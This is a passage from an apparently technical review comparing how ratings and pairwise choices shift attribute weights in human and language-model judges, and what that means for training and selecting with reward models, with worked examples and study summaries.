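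In *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026), three annotators with a checklist of the requirements scored 100 pieces of creative writing on five aspects of quality. A separate study collected preferences for 30 pairs, and the researchers analysed the two independently. Collecting both kinds of label for all the pairs would have taken little more work.

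Researchers can also collect every attribute judgement as a comparison. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses a dataset in which four annotators per pair said which response was more helpful, more truthful and less harmful, and which they preferred overall. These labels could be used to estimate how much each attribute affects the overall choice, but the dataset has no ratings for comparison.

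Comparing a dataset of ratings with a different dataset of choices is not a reliable way to isolate the effect of the labelling format. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the reasons why annotators disagreed in two datasets. Errors in the responses played a part in 24% of the disagreements they examined in HelpSteer2, which uses ratings, and 14% in MultiPref, which uses graded comparisons. This difference doesn't establish that accuracy divides raters more than choosers, because the datasets contained different prompts and responses. The kinds of disagreement also differed, with safety accounting for 16% in MultiPref and none in HelpSteer2. Moreover, the categories describe what people disagreed about, not how much weight they gave it.

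HelpSteer2-Preference, from 2024, is still the closest to what is needed. As in HelpSteer3, annotators rated both responses on five attributes and then gave a graded comparison. The difference in helpfulness ratings correlated .90 with the graded preference, compared with .55 for Dsouza and Kovatchev's students. Much of that gap probably comes from the procedure. The HelpSteer2-Preference annotators could see both responses when making each judgement, and Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar labels for each pair and dropped the pairs with the widest disagreement.

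When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. Wang and colleagues see this as evidence that comparisons capture finer differences than a five-point scale can. The guidelines may also have contributed, because annotators couldn't choose a tie and had to prefer the shorter response if the two seemed otherwise equal. Length could therefore decide a comparison without having affected either rating.

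These guidelines, like HelpSteer3's, ranked instruction following above correctness, and annotators were supposed to favour the higher-ranked quality in any trade-off. If an analysis of these labels found that instruction following had more weight in choices than in ratings, the reason might only be that annotators obeyed the guidelines. Instruction following was also not one of the five attributes they scored, so these ratings can't directly measure the trade-off in the Apollo pair.

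## What language models do as annotators

Many of the preference labels used to train reward models now come from language models. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes pairwise comparison as the standard format for this kind of training and names Kimi K2 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 as models developed with it. Numerical scores are also common, especially from judges that use a rubric.

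Models are convenient for testing the response-format hypothesis. Unlike a person, a model can start each request with no memory of the last, so researchers can have the same judge evaluate the same responses in both formats as many times as they like. Model labels are also cheaper than human ones. In 2023, Bansal and colleagues paid $750 for about 71,000 labels from GPT-3.5 and $1,000 for 6,000 labels from people.

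### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

GPT-3.5's ratings and pairwise choices gave the same result for 42% of 42,000 pairs. In another 49%, one format produced a tie and the other a winner, and in 9% the two formats produced opposite winners. The 42% agreement is only slightly above chance, because two unrelated sets of labels with the same proportions of ties and winners would agree on 38% of pairs.

Ties also arose differently in the two formats. GPT-3.5 rated most responses 5 or 6 out of 7, so the two ratings were equal for 57% of pairs. When choosing between responses, it had no tie option. The researchers asked for each choice twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and recorded a tie if the model's choice changed. This happened for 47% of pairs, close to the 50% that random choices would produce. Most of these ties probably reflect the model's sensitivity to order more than the responses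 themselves.

In a smaller check, GPT-4's ratings and choices disagreed for 50% of pairs, compared with 54–58% for different versions and settings of GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was somewhat more consistent, but this result also includes ties.

It is hard to attribute any of these results to the format because the prompts also differed. The researchers told GPT-3.5 to think step by step before giving a rating, but to print only its answer when making a choice. Reasoning first could change which faults a model notices, whatever kind of answer it gives.

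The wording of the prompts also differed. The choice prompt asked for the "preferred (least wrong) output", which alone could increase the weight given to accuracy. The rating prompt included an example that lost marks partly for not explaining its answers, which could increase the weight given to explanations. A cleaner experiment would use the same criteria and examples in both prompts, and collect both ratings and choices with and without reasoning.

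### Adding a confident tone

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, compared how much irrelevant features of a response affect ratings and pairwise choices. The judges were four models released in 2024, a small and a large one from each of the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families. The researchers had another model rewrite responses in a more confident tone, in wordier and more complex language, or with more politeness and flattery, and told it not to change any facts or figures, even wrong ones.

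The first dataset was MT-Bench, which has 80 questions on subjects such as writing and mathematics, with answers from six older chat models. Each judge first chose between two original answers. The researchers then rewrote the losing answer and asked again, counting a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten one. In the scoring format, the judge scored each answer separately from 1 to 7, and the answer with the higher score counted as its choice.

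| Change to the losing answer | Flips in choices | Flips in scores |
|---|---|---|
| More confident tone | 35.5% | 9.0% |
| Wordier, more complex language | 35.2% | 9.3% |
| More politeness and flattery | 34.9% | 9.7% |

All four judges showed the same pattern, with averages of 32–38% for choices and 9–10% for scores. There was no neutral rewrite for comparison, so some flips may have come from other improvements the rewriting model made. But both formats used the same rewrites, so this wouldn't explain the gap.

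The second dataset is more useful for studying attribute weights. It has 400 prompts, each with a question and three formatting instructions that a program can check. The researchers told the judges to consider only whether a response followed these instructions. When both responses followed all three, the judges should have called a tie, but in pairwise comparisons they often chose the rewritten response.

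The researchers then made what amount to conflict pairs and tested the two larger judges on them. In each pair, one response followed every instruction, while the other broke one, two or three but had a more confident tone. In pairwise comparisons, adding the confident tone made the judges much less likely to choose the response that followed the instructions, especially when the other broke only one or two. When the judges gave scores instead, the tone made little difference.

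This is good evidence that a model's attribute weights can depend on the response format. It also fits the first claim of the hypothesis, since the number of instructions followed is easy to turn into a score, and the judges gave it more weight when scoring.

This result fits the second claim badly. The prompt described instruction following as the most important attribute, and it was also the easiest to defend, so choices should have given it extra weight. Instead, they gave it less weight than ratings did. Someone could reply that a confident tone is actually the most important or convincing attribute for these models, but that reply is circular without separate evidence.

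The result is also the opposite of what research on shopping would suggest, since that research found that easily compared attributes counted for more in choices. Evaluability may explain it better, because a response's tone could seem unremarkable on its own but stand out beside a plainer response. Tripathi and colleagues didn't collect joint ratings, so their experiment can't separate these explanations.

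### Do coarse scores hide the change?

The gap between 35% and 9% might only mean that scores are too coarse to reflect small changes. If a judge using whole-number scores gives one answer a 5 and the other a 4, the second answer has to rise to 6 after rewriting for the preference to flip. In a pairwise comparison, a slight improvement may be enough. The same change in tone could then flip many more choices than scores, even if tone had the same weight in both.

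Tripathi and colleagues used a scoring method that should reveal small changes. They weighted each possible score by the probability the judge assigned to it, so a judge with 60% on 5 and 40% on 6 would give 5.4. But when both responses in a pair followed the instructions equally well, they got identical scores between 85% and 93% of the time. So many ties would be surprising unless the judges put almost all the probability on one score or the researchers rounded the results.

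*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) examines what tied scores conceal. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs of responses, once by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and once by choosing between the two. Ties still occurred on the 0-to-100 scale because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores.

| Source | Judge and scale | Ties in scores | Ties in choices |
|---|---|---|---|
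| Bansal and colleagues | GPT-3.5, 1 to 7 | 57% | 47%, from order reversals |
| Tripathi and colleagues, equally compliant pairs | Four open models, 1 to 7 | 85–93% | 2–7% |
| Landesberg | GPT-5, 0 to 100 | 60% | 4% |

GPT-5 gave equal scores to both responses in 3,662 pairs where the reference labels marked one as better. When it compared the two responses directly, it picked a winner in 98% of these cases and matched the reference 78.5% of the time. So GPT-5 could detect differences that its scores didn't reflect. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) reports a similar pattern for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The Llama model's scores agreed with GPT-4's preferences on 50.1% of pairs, tied on 42.5%, and disagreed on 7.4%.

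Making scores finer removes only some of the conflict between scores and comparisons. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) found that the two conflicted for 23–37% of pairs with a 5-point scale, depending on the judge, and for 15–29% with a 100-point scale and probability weighting. The remaining conflicts aren't all evidence of different weights, because the study also counted a conflict when the comparison was a tie and the scores differed at all. Finer scores make such differences more likely.

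Coarse scores can't easily explain Tripathi and colleagues' result for conflict pairs, however. Rounding can turn a narrow win into a tie but not a loss, so if the confident response had been ahead before rounding, the compliant one could at best have tied. Instead, the compliant response kept getting the higher score about as often as it had before the change in tone. The evidence comes from two judges and one added feature, but it is hard to explain unless the judges weighted tone differently across formats.

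### Random errors or changing criteria

Model judges also contradict themselves within a single format. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) had two small OpenAI models compare the same 29 pairs 50 times each, in random order. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that pair. The median was only 4–6%, so a few very unstable pairs account for much of the average.

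The same judges' average scores differed by less than 0.4 points on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan argues that the judges were often choosing winners with little evidence of a real difference in quality. That may be right for some pairs, but GPT-5's success on pairs it had scored equally suggests that the scores may have missed real differences in others. The responses in Yagubyan's experiment averaged more than 9 out of 10, which left the scores little room to separate them.

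Most of these figures depend on how close in quality the compared responses are. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the pairs responsible for most of the inconsistency are often those that matter least for ranking responses. The effect of closeness can be large. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* reports that GPT-5-Chat's scores and choices agreed for 78% of pairs when the responses came from six models of different abilities, but for only 42% when they all came from one model. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 69% and 33%.

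When the researchers swapped the order of the responses, Gemini's verdicts were inconsistent in 7% of the easier pairs, compared with 14% for GPT-5-Chat, so unstable choices don't explain why Gemini did worse. Perhaps its scores tied more often. A judge's choices can be quite consistent and still conflict with its own scores.

Researchers disagree about what causes the contradictions. Liu and colleagues found circular preferences in 5.0% of sets of four responses for GPT-5.2 and 8.2% for DeepSeek-V3.2, and they treat these mainly as random errors. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* proposes that judges use different criteria for different pairs of answers to the same question. When a judge wrote one rubric per question and used it for every pair, order reversals fell by 16% and logical contradictions by 11%.

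We would expect this improvement if the criteria had been changing, but a rubric might also just make the task easier. Repeating the comparisons would be a better test. If the same circle appears every time, in either order, the judge is probably weighing something differently in each pair. If circles appear and disappear at random, noise is the simpler explanation.

### Rubric judges and simulated respondents

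In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) gave five judges the same rubrics and had each turn them into a single score. They then used each judge's scores to train a copy of the same small model. The trained models scored between 0.296 and 0.339 on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, compared with 0.257 before training. The judges may have weighted the criteria differently, or some may have been better at checking them.

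This experiment also complicates Tripathi and colleagues' advice to use scores for tasks such as instruction following. After training with one of the judges, 97% of the model's responses reached a limit of 4,000 characters, up from 4% before. Longer medical answers can be more complete, but with another judge, a length penalty kept responses short without lowering the HealthBench result. So scores can reward unnecessary length too, at least once a model has been trained to earn high ones. The experiment did not include a pairwise version of the training, so it doesn't show whether choices would have been worse.

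Response format can also change a model's answers when the model isn't judging quality. Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, had models play survey respondents with a given age, gender, region and education level. Each simulated respondent either ticked every option that applied or gave a probability for each option. In 66 of the main analysis's 128 combinations of a model and an answer option, no simulated respondent ticked the option, but every option received some probability.

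In one survey, 22% of real Americans reported visiting an emergency room, but two of the five models simulated no one who reported a visit.

The difference between the formats may need no psychological explanation. If a model estimates a 22% chance that someone has visited an emergency room, it can report "22", but the likeliest answer for that person is still an empty box. The box may stay empty for every one of hundreds of similar people. Doudkin also points out that any probability above zero is enough to avoid an empty option, so the comparison favours probabilities almost by design. Doudkin suggests a psychological motivation for comparing the formats, but says the experiment doesn't identify it as the mechanism.

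### What compatibility could mean for a model

The same caution applies to scale compatibility, because none of these experiments shows that some attributes are harder for a model to convert into a score, or that the scale changes which attributes the model attends to. If a judge gives more weight to instructions when scoring, the term "compatibility" describes the pattern without yet explaining it.

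Models may learn the pattern from people, since their training text includes many marking schemes that award a point per requirement and many reviews in which the writer compares two products and defends a favourite. Alternatively, the pattern may come from the prompt. Yagubyan found that rewording a prompt without changing its meaning changed the majority verdict in 25% of the cases tested. If rewording a rating prompt shifts the weights as much as switching from ratings to choices does, there is little reason to attribute the pattern to the format in particular.

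Researchers could test whether a count of instructions gets extra weight because it resembles a rating on the 1-to-7 scale. They would replace the numbers with seven unfamiliar words and tell the judge their order. If the extra weight disappeared, the resemblance was probably responsible, although the researchers would need to check that the judge could still use the scale properly.

Invented attributes would help test whether models inherit their weighting of attributes from people. A prompt could describe a made-up document format with two requirements and say which one matters more. Models can't have learned from people which of these requirements is easier to defend. If choices still gave extra weight to the requirement the prompt called more important, and that extra weight moved to the other requirement when researchers swapped the labels, the model would be responding to the stated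 priority, not copying a human habit about a particular attribute. It could still have learned from people a general habit of favouring whatever matters most.

Testing a model before and after its training on human preferences could help narrow this down. If the effect appears only after that training, it would point to the preference data or the training method. An effect already present beforehand would point to the pretraining text or to how models answer prompts. Researchers would also need human ratings and choices for the same conflict pairs, because a model can't have learned from people a pattern that people don't show.

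## How different attribute weights make reward models disagree

If people weight attributes differently when rating responses than when choosing between them, reward models trained on the two kinds of data should learn different weights and rank some responses differently. The number of responses they rank differently depends on how much the weights differ and how often a response that is better on one attribute is worse on another.

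### What each loss recovers

Suppose people's ratings follow this pattern:

s = b(x) + u₁a₁(y) + u₂a₂(y) + error

Here a₁ is accuracy, a₂ is instruction following, u₁ and u₂ are the raters' weights, and b(x) is a prompt effect that raises or lowers the ratings of every response to prompt x. If three people rate a response 4, 5 and 6, the prediction with the smallest squared error is their average, 5. With enough data, a regression model therefore learns the average rating each response would get. The random errors average out, leaving the prompt effect and the two weights.

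For people choosing between responses A and B with weights v₁ and v₂, the equivalent is

P(A preferred to B) = σ( k × [ v₁(a₁(A) − a₁(B)) + v₂(a₂(A) − a₂(B)) ] )

The number k measures how consistently they choose. At k = 0 they pick at random, and at a high k they nearly always pick the response with the higher weighted score. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, point out that a Bradley–Terry model with a linear score is logistic regression on the differences between the two options. The regression recovers only the products kv₁ and kv₂, so k and the weights can't be determined separately from the choices.

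Only the ratio of the weights can be compared across formats, because coefficients fitted to pairwise choices also depend on how consistently people choose. If choosers put a weight of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on following instructions, the fitted coefficients are 0.4 and 0.1 when they choose inconsistently (k = 0.5), and 2.4 and 0.6 when they choose consistently (k = 3). Suppose the coefficients from ratings are both 0.5. Comparing 0.4 with 0.5 would suggest that the inconsistent choosers care less about accuracy than the raters do, but they weight accuracy four times as heavily as following instructions, while the raters weight the two equally. Coefficients from ratings have a similar problem, because they all grow if raters use more of the scale.

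Taking the ratio of two attributes' weights removes the effect of overall noise, but not of noise that affects one attribute more than the other. If annotators often misjudge accuracy but can easily count the instructions a response follows, the fitted weight on accuracy will be too low relative to the weight on following instructions. A format that makes errors easier to spot would then seem to raise the importance of accuracy.

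A reward model's attribute weights come from the labels, not the loss. If researchers convert ratings into pairs and train on them with the Bradley–Terry loss, the model should still learn the raters' ratio of attribute weights. Real reward models take text as input, not attribute scores, so they would approach this result only with plenty of data and if the attributes are recognisable in the text.

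### Prompt effects, and choosers without fixed weights

Raters may score all answers to an easy question higher, which can distort the weights in a regression on attributes. If easy questions also tend to have simple instructions, the weight on instruction following will partly reflect how easy the questions are. Comparing two responses to the same prompt avoids this, because the prompt's effect, b(x), appears in both scores and cancels when one is subtracted from the other. Analysts can also remove it from ratings by subtracting each prompt's average rating before estimating the weights.

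This cancellation also discards information. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that rankings within each prompt can't always show which of two language models is better overall. For example, one model might give the better answer to a medical question while the other writes the better birthday poem. The rankings are the same whether the medical answer is slightly better or might save a life. Ratings can record that difference if people use the scale the same way for both prompts.

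Some people's choices don't determine a ratio between attribute weights. If someone always picks the more accurate response, however small the difference, raising the accuracy coefficient always improves the fit. The estimate grows until training stops, so its size depends on the training settings. The ratio is still undetermined if the person breaks ties by instruction following. In the Apollo example, where accuracy is 0 or 1 and instruction following runs from 0 to 1, any accuracy weight above the instruction weight reproduces all of this person's choices, so a ratio of 1.1 fits them as well as a ratio of 100.

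Other choosers might ignore a difference of one factual error but not of two. Consider three responses:

| Response | Factual errors | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 3 |
| Q | 1 | 4 |
| R | 2 | 5 |

This person prefers Q to P and R to Q because the responses in each pair differ by only one error, so they choose the one that follows instructions better. But they prefer P to R because R has two more errors, which is too many. These choices are circular, so a Bradley–Terry model trained on equal numbers of the three comparisons would give all three responses the same score. The fitted ratio also depends on which pairs are in the dataset. This person will seem to care more about instructions if most pairs are close in accuracy, and more about accuracy if most are far apart.

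### A worked example

As a hypothetical example, suppose that accuracy and instruction following vary independently across the responses to a prompt, each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Raters give each attribute a weight of 0.5, while choosers give accuracy 0.8 and instruction following 0.2. Suppose also that the reward model trained on each group's data recovers that group's ratio of weights exactly.

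Each pair of weights can be drawn as an arrow, with accuracy on one axis and instruction following on the other. The length of an arrow doesn't affect how a model orders responses, so the models differ only by the angle θ between the arrows:

cos θ = (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) / ( √(0.5² + 0.5²) × √(0.8² + 0.2²) ) = 0.5 / 0.583 = 0.857

θ = 31°

The difference between two random responses is also an arrow, and under these assumptions it is equally likely to point in any direction. The models order the pair differently if it points into one of two 31° wedges, which happens with probability

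2 × 31 / 360 = 0.17

So the models disagree on about 17% of random pairs. All of these are conflict pairs, because both models favour a response that is better on both attributes. Half of all pairs here are conflict pairs, so the models disagree on about a third of conflict pairs.

Some conflict pairs are not close enough for the shift in weights to change which response wins. In the Apollo example, Response A wins whenever the accuracy weight is above 2/7, so it wins at both 0.5 and 0.8.

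Selection makes the difference between the models more visible. Suppose a developer generates 64 responses to a prompt and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. Only the order of the scores matters for this kind of selection, as Sun and colleagues note. The highest of 64 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is 2.344 on average. The selected response's expected gain on an attribute is 2.344 times that attribute's weight, divided by the length of the arrow:

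| Reward model | Gain in accuracy | Gain in instruction following |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 2.344 × 0.5 / 0.707 = 1.66 | 2.344 × 0.5 / 0.707 = 1.66 |
| Trained on choices | 2.344 × 0.8 / 0.825 = 2.27 | 2.344 × 0.2 / 0.825 = 0.57 |

The model trained on choices improves more in accuracy but loses about two thirds of the improvement in instruction following. An overall score would mostly hide this tradeoff. Each model's selections still achieve 85.7% of the best possible gain when judged by the other group's weights.

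Slovic and colleagues had students predict companies' market value. Dollar value had a weight of 0.64 when students answered in dollars and 0.32 when they answered in ranks. These weightings are 35° apart and would reverse 20% of pairs if the attributes were independent. The weights for course grades (0.51 and 0.40) are 12° apart and would reverse 7%. Both experiments used units that matched the answer scale, but quality ratings have no such units, so 17% is probably a high guess for AI responses if scale compatibility is the only cause.

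The angle works the same way with more attributes. Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident tone affected model judges much more in choices than in scores. Suppose ratings weight accuracy, instruction following and confidence of tone at (0.5, 0.5, 0), and choices weight them at (0.5, 0.2, 0.3). The angle is then 37°, and the two reward models disagree on 20% of pairs. Best-of-64 selection with the model trained on choices would raise confidence of tone by 1.14 standard deviations and instruction following by 0.76.

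Real reward models also make errors, so two models trained on separate samples of ratings would disagree on some pairs. A study of trained models would need to measure that rate of disagreement as a baseline before attributing any disagreement to the format.

### When the attributes go together

Accuracy and instruction following are often correlated, since a capable model tends to do both well. If their correlation is ρ, the equation for the angle becomes

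cos θ = √( (0.5 + 0.5ρ) / (0.68 + 0.32ρ) )

and the results change as follows:

| Correlation | Pairs ordered differently | Ratings model, gain on each attribute | Choices model, gain in accuracy | Choices model, gain in instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 26% | 1.17 | 2.28 | −0.65 |
| 0 | 17% | 1.66 | 2.27 | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 11% | 2.03 | 2.30 | 1.53 |
| 0.8 | 6% | 2.22 | 2.33 | 2.04 |

When the two attributes have a correlation of 0.8, the two models choose similar responses even though their weights are as different as before. A response that is better on one attribute is usually better on the other, so the models disagree on few pairs.

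A negative correlation has the opposite effect. At −0.5, selecting a response with the model trained on choices leads to worse instruction following than picking one at random, even though the model gives instruction following a positive weight. This could happen with prompts that set a strict word limit, if more careful answers tend to exceed it. The relevant correlation is between accuracy and instruction following among candidate responses to the same prompt. Across a whole benchmark, the two may rise together only because some prompts are easier.

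Correlated attributes in the training data cause a different problem. If accurate responses nearly always follow instructions, the labels contain little evidence about the trade-off between the two, and the reward model may estimate either group's weights poorly. *From Approximation to Emergence* similarly warns that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a reward model may learn coarse preferences about format or refusals but not subtle differences in truthfulness. Two models trained on such data could agree on a test set of similar pairs and still disagree when a developer uses them to choose among 64 good answers.

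### Reward models trained on each format

Bansal and colleagues trained separate reward models on GPT-3.5's ratings and on its choices, then compared the responses these models selected. Each reward model picked the best of 64 responses from Alpaca-7B to each of 553 new instructions. People compared the selected responses with answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model, and the researchers counted each tie as half a win.

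Each reward model did better than the other when people judged in the format it was trained on, though the difference was tiny when they judged by rating. When people judged by choosing, a random Alpaca response won 33.9% of the time, the ratings model's selection won 39.2%, and the choices model's selection won 45.1%. When people judged by rating, the ratings model improved on a random response by 5 percentage points and the choices model by 4.3.

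The researchers repeated the comparison in several ways, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In one version, they replaced the 7-billion-parameter reward models with RoBERTa-Large, a much smaller language model. In another, they fine-tuned Alpaca on the selected responses and judged the new model's answers. The table shows how far ahead (+) or behind (−) the choices model was, in percentage points.

| Comparison | Judge | Judged by choice | Judged by rating |
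|---|---|---|---|
| Original reward models | People | +5.9 | −0.7 |
| RoBERTa reward models | GPT-3.5 | +3.4 | −5.7 |
| RoBERTa, both trained with the pairwise loss | GPT-3.5 | +2.3 | −4.0 |
| Alpaca fine-tuned on selected responses | GPT-3.5 | +1.3 | −1.0 |

The third row is the most useful control because the original models differed in their loss as well as their labels. For this row, the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and trained both models with the pairwise loss. The reversal shrank by about a third, which suggests that much of it comes from the labels, as the derivation predicts. Part of the remaining difference could come from the conversion, because 57% of the pairs had equal ratings and could not be used for training.

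Bansal and colleagues report results separately for three groups of instructions, and the same reversal appears in all three. In one group, however, the models differed by only 0.2 points when judged by rating.

Different weights would produce this pattern. In the worked example, each model's selections also do best under the weights that model learned. Noise in the training labels would not explain the pattern well, because it should make one reward model worse in both evaluations.

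But the human result is statistically weak. With one judgement for each of 553 instructions, a win rate has a standard error of up to 2.1 points. The 5.9-point lead is about twice the standard error of a difference between two such rates, and the 0.7-point reversal could easily be chance. The reversals are larger with GPT-3.5 as judge, but GPT-3.5 also supplied the training labels. A reward model that learned any quirk of GPT-3.5's ratings would do well when GPT-3.5 rated its selections, even if the quirk had nothing to do with accuracy or instructions.

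This explanation is also difficult to support because the judges were human, while the reward models learned from GPT-3.5. For it to work, the weights of people and GPT-3.5 would have to shift in a similar direction. That could be true, but GPT-3.5's rating and choice prompts also differed, and seeing one response rather than two could affect both people and models.

The most direct test would be to score the selected responses on their attributes, but nobody did this. If the choices model selected more accurate responses and the ratings model selected responses that followed more instructions, different weights would be a much more convincing explanation of the disagreement. Researchers could run this test without training anything new if they still have the selected responses.

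### Equal accuracy with both responses in view

*HelpSteer2-Preference*, from late 2024, compares regression and Bradley–Terry training more cleanly, because its ratings and pairwise choices cover the same responses. Wang and colleagues trained 70-billion-parameter Llama models on each kind of label and tested them on RewardBench. The best regression model, which predicted only helpfulness, scored 93.0%, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7%. The researchers concluded that neither the data format nor the training method matters much, as long as the training uses all the information in the labels.

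The two models could still order responses differently. In the worked example, if a benchmark's correct answers reflected weights exactly midway between the two arrows, each model would be 15.5° from those weights and would get 91.4% of the pairs right, yet the models would disagree with each other on 17%. Two models that each score near 93% could disagree on a similar share of pairs. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues would have had to report how often the models chose the same response.

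The annotation procedure also made the weights unlikely to differ, because annotators saw both responses when rating and followed guidelines that settled the trade-offs. So the result is good evidence that the two losses can work equally well, but weak evidence about ratings made one response at a time and choices made without such guidelines.

Combining the formats worked better than using either alone. When Wang and colleagues started from the regression model and continued training on graded comparisons, the score rose to 93.7%. Extrapolating in the direction of that change raised it to 94.1%. Training in the reverse order, starting from the Bradley–Terry model and continuing with ratings, gave only 92.2%. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave scores from about −34 to 3, and they suggest the reverse order did worse because a model that starts with such scores makes huge errors when it has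 to predict helpfulness from 0 to 4.

The comparisons added information that the ratings lacked. When the researchers converted the ratings into pairs and used those for the second stage, the score was 92.9%, no better than the regression model alone. The extra information could be a different set of weights or finer distinctions between responses with equal ratings.

They found a larger difference when they trained language models directly on the pairs using direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares answers, the model trained on graded comparisons scored 40.4% and the one trained on converted ratings scored 32.6%. In a separate test, the model trained on comparisons also gave shorter answers, averaging 1,502 characters compared with 1,609. This may be because the guidelines favoured the shorter of two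 otherwise equal responses. If so, the comparison format did teach a different preference, but because of a written rule rather than because people judge differently when they choose between responses than when they rate them.

Later projects have mostly combined the formats instead of comparing what reward models learn from each. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang and colleagues added reward models that write a critique before giving a score. *PaTaRM* (2025) uses pairwise preferences to train a reward model without rating labels. *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on image generation, also trains its reward model with pairwise preferences, but the finished model scores one image at a time. One reason for scoring images separately is that smaller models often gave a different answer when the order of the images was reversed. Although a model like this produces numerical scores, it may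 still have learned the attribute weights people use when choosing between two options.

A fair comparison of the two kinds of training also needs reference scores that don't favour either one. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* trained a vision-language model to score paintings using the model's own judgements as labels. Its average rank correlation with expert scores was 0.557 after training on its own ratings and 0.628 after training on its own pairwise choices. But the order of the expert scores came mainly from pairwise choices, while ratings set the scale. If experts weight attributes differently when they choose than when they rate, those scores favour the model trained on choices, just as evaluation by pairwise choice did in Bansal and colleagues' experiment.

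### Pooling formats as if they shared one reward

In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues let people compare two robot movements with a slider instead of a choice. Like most researchers who pool formats, they assume that each person has one set of weights. A choice shows only which movement has the higher weighted score, while the slider also shows by how much. Wilde and colleagues prove that, without noise, the worst-case error is never greater with slider answers than with choices on the same pairs.

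The proof assumes that the weights are the same in both formats. Suppose one option is better by 1 standard deviation on the first attribute and worse by 2 on the second. Its lead is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 with weights of (0.8, 0.2), but 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 with weights of (0.5, 0.5). If someone used the first weights to choose and the second to set the slider, no single set of weights would fit both answers, and the slider's extra detail would describe a different preference from the one behind the choice.

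It may be reasonable to assume that people weight attributes the same way when using a slider as when making a choice. A slider between two options is a graded comparison, and Fischer and Hawkins's results suggest that people weight attributes in graded comparisons much as they do in choices. Assuming the same weights for separate ratings and choices is riskier.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz et al., 2026) combines ratings, comparisons, demonstrations and signals to stop, with a separate equation linking each type of feedback to a shared reward. For ratings, the model can learn cutpoints, which are the reward levels where one rating changes to the next, such as from 3 to 4. These needn't be evenly spaced, so the model can handle people who use the scale differently. Moving a cutpoint can change a response's rating but not which response has the higher reward, so cutpoints can't change the ratio between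 two attributes' weights.

Baur and colleagues tested what happens when one type of feedback is worse than the model assumes. In simple simulated tasks, the combined model kept at least 90% of its performance when they corrupted the comparisons, the ratings or the stop signals, but only 38–50% when they corrupted the demonstrations. The corrupted comparisons and ratings were noisier but still came from the same reward. More data averages out that kind of noise but doesn't correct a shift in attribute weights. All the feedback was simulated, and the researchers leave the systematic biases of real people to future work.

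Averaging reward models doesn't avoid the problem. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) trained models on six kinds of simulated feedback, including ratings from 1 to 10 and pairwise comparisons, and averaged their predictions. The combined model matched the best single type of feedback in one simulated walking task but did no better than the average type in another. The ratings and comparisons came from the same true reward, so a combined model can fall short even when both formats are based on the same standard of what is good.

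Other projects convert one format into the other. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) turns scientists' ratings of AI-generated hypotheses into pairs to train a Bradley–Terry model. The model should weight attributes as people do when they rate, even though it is trained with a pairwise loss. The project learns a separate reward for each dimension of quality, so the weighting between dimensions matters only if someone later combines the rewards.

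In the worked example, pooling equal numbers of equally consistent labels from both groups would put the weights midway between the two arrows. The pooled model would order 8.6% of pairs differently from each group. It might still predict held-out labels well, since those also come from both groups, so good predictions would not show that it was averaging two rankings. If one format had more labels or less noise, the pooled weights would move towards that format. The trade-off between accuracy and instructions would therefore depend partly on how many labels of each kind the developer had bought.

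Baur and colleagues' approach could allow for this, because each type of feedback already has its own equation. A developer could estimate separate attribute weights for ratings and comparisons, then check whether the weights differ. If they did, the developer would have two rewards and would need some other reason to prefer one.

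## Measuring the weights and choosing a format

When ratings and choices imply different attribute weights, comparing the two can't show which is wrong. That requires a set of correct weights, which an experimenter can supply by telling people what to value. Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) did this with ski trips in *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*.

### Applying known weights

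Eighty MBA students imagined selecting ski trips for a travel company. Bars on the screen showed how much the company valued five attributes, including cost, slope quality and the chance of good snow. The attributes had weights of 36%, 28%, 16%, 11% and 9%. Each attribute had three levels, and the step from worst to middle was worth as much as the step from middle to best.

The students practised on simple choices and matching problems, and the computer corrected their mistakes. They didn't practise rating, but they learned that the best possible trip was a 9 and the worst a 1. Each student then rated 18 trips, chose the best of three trips 18 times, and completed 18 matching tasks. In the matching tasks, the missing value was always that of the most important attribute. The bars stayed on screen throughout, and students earned a bonus of around $5 that depended on their accuracy. In a second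 study, with 60 students, most of the steps between levels were unequal.

Huber and colleagues estimated the weights behind the students' answers and compared them with the company's:

| | Equal steps: choice | Equal steps: rating | Equal steps: matching | Unequal steps: choice | Unequal steps: rating | Unequal steps: matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in the top attribute's weight | −7% | −9% | +46% | −9% | −21% | +23% |
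| Error in the weight of the lower step | +39% | +18% | +6% | +30% | +21% | −5% |
| Seconds per judgement | 19 | 11 | 26 | 48 | 20 | 53 |
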